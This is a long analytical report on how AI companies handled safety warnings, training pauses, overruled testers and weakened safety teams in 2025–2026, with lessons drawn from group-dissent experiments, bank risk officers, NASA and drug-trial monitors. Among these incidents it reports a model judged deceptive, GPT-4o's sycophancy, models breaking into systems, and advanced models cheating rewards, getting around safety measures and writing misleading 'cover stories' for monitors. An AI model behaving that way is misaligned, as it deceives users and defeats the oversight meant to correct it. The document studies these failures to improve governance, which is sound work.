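| Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Mythos Preview restriction, April 2026 | Weak | Weak | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| OpenAI's August pause | Strong | Possible | Weak | Weak | Possible |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Strong | Possible | Weak | Possible | Unknown |
| OpenAI's September pause | Strong | Possible | Possible | Weak | Possible |
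| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak | Strong |
| Anthropic's November delay | Possible | Strong | Weak | Possible | Unknown |

Public incidents are the best explanation for the three training pauses. In each case, a model had reached a system that it should not have reached, and the company stopped training soon afterwards. Testers would deserve credit for the pauses only if they had found the same weaknesses earlier. The incidents are a weaker explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face break-in and would have released GPT-6.1 too if bad publicity had been the only obstacle. But after that summer's incidents, executives had good reason to fear the consequences of releasing a model they knew was deceptive, and the same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

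Lawmakers wanted the companies to slow down, but President Donald Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents that prompted the letter may also have caused the pauses.

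The signatories include Amodei, who decides on releases; Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, whom the company had made its Responsible Scaling Officer; and Jakub Pachocki, who as OpenAI's chief scientist has a veto over training runs. So several of the people with the power to stop a model had already said in public that they wanted the option of slowing down. They may have needed little persuading from their own testers, in which case the testers had less influence than the decisions suggest.

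A political explanation fits the November delay best. Voters had just shown their anger about AI and data centres in the midterm elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Employees' fears about unreleased models had become public only six days before the announcement. Amodei used the announcement to argue that a federal body should be able to decide when companies must pause training, which is more persuasive from a company that has just delayed its own model. He also hoped that other developers would follow Anthropic's example. The weakness in the filters was still real, but these circumstances help to explain why Anthropic announced the delay in an essay about policy.

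OpenAI was short of computing power in September and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was so heavily used, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing training would have freed chips for paying customers, and cancelling a model built for long tasks would have avoided a further rise in demand. The shortage cannot explain the August pause, because Astra had not yet launched, but it may have made a pause easier to accept in September. However, a company that wanted only to save computing power would have had no reason to call its new model deceptive.

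A company could gain commercially from restricting a model by marketing its caution to worried customers, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A company can also sell the restricted access itself, since a model that only selected defenders may use fully is attractive to those defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

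The summer was a bad time for OpenAI to pause, however. Its revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Anthropic had revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up, and a pause would have made them more anxious.

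刘 also reports a more cynical suggestion from online commentators, that "safety" might become the standard excuse for a failed training run. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an excuse from a real safety problem. The evidence from August counts against this suggestion, because OpenAI restarted its largest run and released a much stronger model within weeks. In September, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, which suggests it wasn't seeking credit for caution. Deception is also an embarrassing reason to give. If GPT-6.1 had merely been disappointing, OpenAI could have dropped it without comment, since few people outside the company were expecting it.

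A successor that is nearly ready makes any sacrifice smaller. This applied in a mild form in August, when Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The effect on GPT-6.1 was greater. Let g be what OpenAI would have gained each week from selling GPT-6.1 instead of the older model, and T the number of weeks until the next model replaced it. Cancelling then cost OpenAI about

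g × T

in lost sales. If GPT-6.1 had come out on October 1, the earliest date in its planned launch month, T would have been at most seven weeks, because GPT-6.2 was available by November 17. With a successor six months away, OpenAI would have given up nearly four times as much. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, followed by two other GPT-6 models, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

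The cancellation therefore shows that executives would give up several weeks of sales because of a bad test result, but not that they would give up half a year. OpenAI may also have built GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6.1 further, in which case it delayed and renamed the model rather than cancelling it. Barez's warning would then matter more, because training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause.

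## Internal warnings that were overruled and teams that lost their standing

Companies themselves announced most of the known pauses and delays of 2025 and 2026. Warnings that failed to stop a release usually come out later, through former employees, reporters or lawsuits. Nearly all the detailed cases concern OpenAI, partly because many of its safety staff have left and several former insiders testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. These cases don't show that OpenAI overrules its testers more often than its rivals do. The fullest account comes from OpenAI itself.

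### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had been uneasy before the launch.

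The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In reinforcement learning, each reply's score combines several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. One change added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

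Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. A user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' approval and 1 − w the weight on the main signal, the flattering reply wins when

0.4w > 0.2(1 − w),

which means when w is more than a third. If w starts at 0.25, a change that adds 0.07 brings it to 0.32 and does no damage. Two such changes bring it to 0.39, and training now rewards flattery, although each change passed its own test.

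Before the launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety and tried it on a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, mainly to track its progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot.

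The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update. Its account doesn't name the person who decided.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

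Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and the user trial overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight, since outsiders don't know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If one update in 20 were badly sycophantic, and testers felt uneasy about 60% of those and 15% of the others, an update that made them uneasy would have only about a 17% chance of being badly sycophantic, compared with 5% for updates overall.

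But the user trial should not have reassured anyone, because people like flattery. Users might approve of 95% of sycophantic updates and only 70% of the others. If so, their approval further raises the chance that the update was bad, to about 22%. OpenAI would have had good reason to wait a few days and find out what was bothering the testers.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It also promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. The company began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

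The new rules gave the testers a better argument but no new authority over decisions. OpenAI had consulted them in April 2025, and it did not say that any of them could now stop a launch or demand a written answer. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 before it had finished its better tests for conversations about emotional distress. Still, deception was one of its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, whereas its tests in early 2025 had mostly just tracked deception. The new rules may have made that decision easier, though that summer's break-ins probably did too.

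### Compressed tests and bypassed reviews

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and staff had one week to test the model for catastrophic risks, according to a Washington Post report republished that July by the Sun Journal. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Some employees complained about the rush, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

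Staff expected the model to pass, so they were complaining about the schedule rather than a known fault. A representative of the Preparedness team said a week was enough, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed on a fallback plan with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

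The fallback was a good idea because it made a bad result much easier to act on. But the team still had to find the problem within a week, and it had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that its practices were still rigorous and suggested such descriptions were unfair.

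Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had bypassed the board.

Kokotajlo's account appeared in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the still unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

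A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this in June 2024, saying that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using older models. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Indian test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

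The allegation has some support from other insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. Altman had also told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

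Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati described a similar problem in a deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that Musk's lawyers made a related allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened to the safety reviews.

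A company could prevent most of these disputes by building the review into its release software. Engineers could not send users to a new model until the safety board entered its approval, and lawyers would have to enter any exemption themselves. If someone skipped the review, the company could see from the record who had allowed it.

Advisers who objected to OpenAI's planned "adult mode" lost at first but later got what they wanted. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. In January 2026 the company briefed its Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight outside researchers and experts, on the plan. The members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks.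 One warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI kept working on adult mode anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company's age check had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would let in 120,000 of every million minors using ChatGPT, even if none tried to deceive it.

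In late March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's stated reason is close to the council's first objection, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes pushback from employees and investors, and two earlier delays. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week, so it may have been cutting back on consumer products in general. The advisers had been right about the age checks, but OpenAI made its decision two months after they objected, and investors can put more pressure on a company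 than an unpaid or part-time council can.

The council seems to have found it easier to add features than to stop them. In OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published between the objection and the retreat, the company credited the council and its network of physicians with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Such a feature costs little and doesn't require the company to give up a product.

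### How teams lose influence when nobody overrules them

A company can weaken a team by withholding resources, without rejecting any of its advice. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to prevent existential risks from AI far more advanced than today's, and promised 20% of its computing power for the work. It never delivered the computing power, according to unnamed sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Control of that share would have put the team at the top of the scale of authority. Without it, the team could not run the experiments it proposed.

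Promises of this kind can also lose value as a company grows. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 was about three times the previous year's. If computing power grows at that pace, a team with a fixed allocation equal to 20% of today's total will have less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. A company making such a promise therefore needs to specify whether the allocation will grow with the company and by what date the team will receive it.

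Both leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI responded to criticism that summer by saying it was proud of its record on safety and considered rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial.

Changes of leadership can weaken a team even if the company keeps it. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person there with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post about nine months later to work on healthcare applications. By then OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put governance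 under the Safety Advisory Group. Each new head needs time to learn which executives will listen and what the company has already promised, even if the team's charter stays the same.

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. The team had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can, and worried especially that a few companies would control too much of it. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She left after finding none that would let her do the same kind of work, The Mendocino Voice reported. In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

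There is a reasonable case for such changes. Specialists in a separate team may study a problem for months without affecting the company's products. In April 2025 OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. If one of them had been on the team that prepared the GPT-4o update, the team might have recognised the testers' complaint as sycophancy. A single governance group can also make responsibilities clearer. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

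Spreading specialists across product teams increases their reach only if there are enough of them. Ten specialists in a central team can give each of 40 product teams ten hours a week. If the company places them full-time in ten of those teams, they will hear about problems there earlier, but the other 30 teams will have nobody. The company gains from the move if it knows which ten products are the most dangerous, or if it hires more specialists.

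Some subjects also don't fit naturally into a product team. A psychiatrist can work on ChatGPT's replies, and a security expert can work on a coding agent. But no product manager needs to know whether a few companies will have too much power, or whether today's methods could control a much more capable model. When a company dissolves a team that studies these questions, the work may stop even if all the staff find good jobs.

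OpenAI continued its safety work after the reorganisations. It held back models several times in 2026, after it had dissolved all these teams, but executives made those decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether the specialists had gained or lost influence. Comparing the specialists' rights before and after each move would be more informative. A specialist who joins a product team but loses a budget and a route to the chief executive has probably lost influence, even if they attend more meetings.

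### Career risk and the warnings that become public

Specialists may keep quiet if they expect to be punished for speaking up. In June 2024 nine current and former OpenAI employees organised a public letter calling for better protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories objected that confidentiality agreements barred staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

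OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, and Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about it. The company also pointed to its anonymous hotline.

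The clause made it harder for the public to learn about objections, though it applied to people who had left and so did not directly stop anyone from objecting inside the company. Most employees are less willing than Kokotajlo to lose a fortune, and those who need a visa or hope to work for another AI developer have more reasons to be careful.

The people who do speak make it seem that companies ignore their specialists more often than they do, because testers whom managers overruled have more reason to go to a reporter. For example, a company might receive 100 serious warnings, heed 80 and overrule 20. If 5% of the heeded warnings and half of the overruled ones became public, outsiders would hear of four that were heeded and ten that were overruled, and would conclude that the company ignores about 70% of its warnings rather than 20%.

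An overruled warning is also more likely to become known if it was right, which makes the people who gave warnings look wiser than they were on average. OpenAI would have had little reason to mention its testers' unease if the April 2025 update had gone well. Companies' announcements of their own pauses skew the public record in the other direction, so neither kind of story gives a reliable rate. Neither covers teams that have stopped giving warnings because nobody listens.

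### Doubts about the strongest models

In September 2026 a researcher named Marks resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

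Two months later, Axios reported that such doubts were widespread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

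The sources gave two technical reasons. First, more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and this cheating can include getting around safety measures. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them. This is especially serious for safety reviews because Anthropic's argument that its earlier models were unlikely to commit sabotage relied partly on reading their reasoning.

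Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared that executives would put profits first. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about senior employees, unless the most worried are senior researchers rather than executives. Executives may also be worried but unwilling to stop alone. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. If competition is the main obstacle, a stronger internal red team would help less than its supporters hope, because the people who overrule it would already agree with it.

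OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Six days later it announced the six-week delay of its latest model.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but it doesn't show how many employees share these doubts. People who are content with their company's safety work had less reason to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't describe an overruled warning, since the employees were worried about models that neither company had released.

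Some insiders want the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with them. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and METR's findings on rogue deployments support that view. The proposal would also weaken many of the reviewers' rights, because most of the developers' rules call for their review when a model is about to be released. If there is no release, reviewers need authority over training and internal use, like the veto OpenAI's head of safety has over training runs.

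## What experiments and other industries show about dissent with authority

No AI company has made the same decision both with and without a powerful critic. Psychologists have come close to this comparison in the laboratory by giving many groups the same problem and varying how people disagree. Banks, space agencies, drug companies and armed forces have also given critics different amounts of power, and in some cases the results are public.

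### Assigned critics and real dissenters

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan gave groups a business case and one of three ways to discuss it. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a recommendation, the others attacked it, and the writers revised it until everyone could accept it. In structured debate, which researchers call dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy and structured debate both led to better recommendations than consensus, and the structured debate groups identified the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

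Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation: the groups that argued produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while the consensus groups did not. Requiring critics to attack a plan can therefore help even when they know no more than the planners. The lower satisfaction matters more for a standing red team than for a group that breaks up after one session, because the red team needs the same engineers to keep answering its questions.

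Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Devil's advocacy did better than relying on a single expert's recommendation, while the results for structured debate were less consistent. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from 50 years. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, but case and field studies with practising managers supported structured debate, possibly because managers with a real decision to make need an alternative as well as a criticism. A red team may therefore get further by proposing that an AI assistant prepare payments without changing account numbers than by proving that the assistant is unsafe.

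Fjermestad also points out that the experiments left out leadership. None of them included a critic who could stop a project or a chief executive who could ignore the critic. They can therefore show whether criticism improves a group's thinking, but not how much authority the critic should have.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. Nemeth describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the earlier one, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the rest of the group were scripted, and one member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the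 member to play devil's advocate.

People who faced a real dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who heard the same arguments from a devil's advocate came up with more reasons why their original view was right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the assigned critic as convincing as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. The accomplice was either a real dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown to the group, known to oppose the script, or known to match it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Even an advocate who believed the objections had no such effect,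 so the experimenter's request was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people think differently when someone is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position.

This is a problem for OpenAI's dissent reports on training runs, because somebody has to write one whether or not they object to the run. A chief scientist could read a forceful report as a performance and come away more confident. The company might do better to find people who already disagree. If 20% of qualified staff doubt a safety case, a rota will pick a doubter one time in five. An open invitation to ten of them would reach at least one doubter with a probability of

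1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

although the doubter still has to feel safe enough to reply. It would also help if critics stated separately whether they themselves would go ahead with the run.

Nemeth is sceptical of red teams too, because many rely on role-play. This objection is weaker when a team can demonstrate a failure. An executive can dismiss an argument because objecting is the red team's job, but can't so easily dismiss a log showing that the assistant sent $40,000 to a criminal. The experimental result applies more to teams that attack safety arguments, because they often can't demonstrate their objections. The experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether the group made the right decision, and the participants weren't working towards a launch date.

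Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found similar results with people who had more experience of organisations. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, they studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including a member who actually preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did, and members' confidence in their choice was an important part of the explanation. An AI team whose members all expect a model to be safe may likewise choose tests that are likely to confirm it.

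Real disagreement and a formal procedure may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey examined whether groups would keep putting money into a losing choice. This tendency was weaker in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members also started with different preferences. Of the experiments, this one is closest to a company deciding whether to continue an expensive training run. In a dissertation on intelligence analysis, Coulthart also found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy is effective. That is compatible with Nemeth's results, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one.

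A company that wants dissent to be both sincere and routine should hire people who doubt its claims and give them a fixed place in the process. Evan Hubinger reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and later publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned in protest. He is closer to a real dissenter than someone chosen by rota would be.

### Banks with stronger risk officers

Banks employ risk officers to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses reward risk-taking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave these officers more standing took fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and combined six facts about each into an index. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to set the weights, so they didn't have to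 decide which facts mattered most. The counterparts in the last column are only suggestions.

| Part of the index | Average, 1994–2009 | Possible counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% of cases | A head of safety with responsibility for all models |
| The officer is an executive of the bank | 40.2% | The head of safety is an executive |
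| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% | The same |
| The officer's pay without shares, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% | The same |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% | A director on the safety committee understands how advanced models fail |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 43.9% | The safety committee meets often enough to examine each major launch |

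The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 13.2% lower the following year, which would reduce an average loss of 4.7% to about 4.1%. Comparing different banks gave a smaller difference of 5.4%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

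A cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and appoint a strong risk officer, and the officer would then get credit for the bank's caution. There is some evidence for this, since the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

Comparing each bank with itself in other years removes the effect of a culture that never changes. But a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's later caution should not affect those earlier decisions. The link with lower risk remained, although banks of similar size may also share regulators and lines of business that influence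 their later risks. The researchers think it is very difficult to separate the effect of stronger controls from that of a changed appetite for risk, and conclude only that changes in appetite can't account for the whole result.

The officer's power alone was not enough. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither was significantly linked to changes in tail risk within the same bank. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight. Effective authority therefore most plausibly requires both a senior officer and directors who understand the subject and meet often. Having the title is certainly too little, since only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 but all of them did by 2008, when the crisis was exposing how badly some had judged their risks.

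The index is also a poor guide to any single bank. JPMorgan scored 1.18 before the crisis and Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average, and came so close to collapse in 2008 that it had to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

AI companies have some of the same controls as banks, such as the OpenAI board committee that can delay a release, but they lack the banks' long record of losses. The bank study had almost 1,000 yearly observations, and share prices recorded every bad day. Five AI developers would provide 25 observations in five years, and a model's most serious failure might occur once or never. Investors may not press for stronger controls either, because in the bank study these went with higher share returns only during the crisis.

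### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven crew members. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests.

Investigators of the 1986 Challenger accident had described the same weakness as "silent safety", a system in which budget cuts had left the safety staff without enough people, independence or authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a much better system 17 years later. According to Warwick, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

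The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical standards, to decide which events count as anomalies and to verify independently that a shuttle is ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The power over anomalies matters because NASA had grown used to foam strikes and come to treat them as a maintenance problem. An AI company can likewise come to treat a serious finding as routine if the product team decides how severe it is.

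Some of the board's other recommendations would remove the need to win an argument. For example, it wanted pictures of every shuttle in orbit to be a standard requirement, so that an engineer would no longer have to persuade a manager to ask for them. Similarly, OpenAI has a rule that a training run should pause if staff can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes.

NASA soon set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and reviews, according to its plan for returning to flight. It also created the technical authority, then reorganised it in 2006 to give engineering and safety staff a chain of command separate from the programme managers.

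In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam on part of the fuel tank might still come loose. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials put their objections in writing but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. But the process did what a company might want: the decision-maker heard the objection, a fallback limited the danger, and the record showed who had accepted the risk.

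No shuttle was lost in the 22 flights between the accident and the end of the programme in 2011. It is tempting to credit the reforms, but NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%.

NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit. There is little evidence of what the technical authority itself achieved.

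The board considered a reporting line and a budget outside the programme the most important condition. AI companies have only partly adopted this, because their safety staff usually depend on executives who also want the product to succeed. The board also put outside pressure on NASA by making a detailed plan for the new authority a condition of flying again and asking for annual reports to Congress. AI companies mostly set their own conditions for resuming work after a pause.

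### Why drug companies follow advice they could reject

In a large drug trial, the patients, their doctors and the company's trial staff usually don't know who is getting the drug, but a data monitoring committee does. The committee consists of a few outside doctors and at least one statistician, who compare the groups during the trial and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, appoints and pays the members and makes the final decision. US law requires such a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent.

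The committees that monitor drug trials formally only advise, but sponsors seem to follow their advice in most cases. In December 2006 the committee for Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it with a standard drug and 51 among those taking the standard drug alone, with about 7,500 patients in each group. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent about $800 million developing the drug, but it stopped the trial and abandoned the drug the same day.

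Three conditions make such advice hard to reject. To begin with, the sponsor and the committee agree before the trial how strong the evidence must be. This prevents arguments about the standard after the results are in, and it also protects good drugs from false alarms. If a committee looked at the data five times and used the ordinary 5% significance level each time, a drug with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, sets the threshold for look k out of five at

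z = 2.04 × √(5/k),

where z is the difference between the groups in standard errors. The threshold is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last, so only overwhelming evidence ends a trial early. Committees usually accept weaker evidence when a drug seems to be doing harm.

AI companies have the reverse problem when they adjust a model and test it again until it passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test. After five attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if none of the adjustments helped. A company could limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure, but it would have to set these rules before it saw any results.

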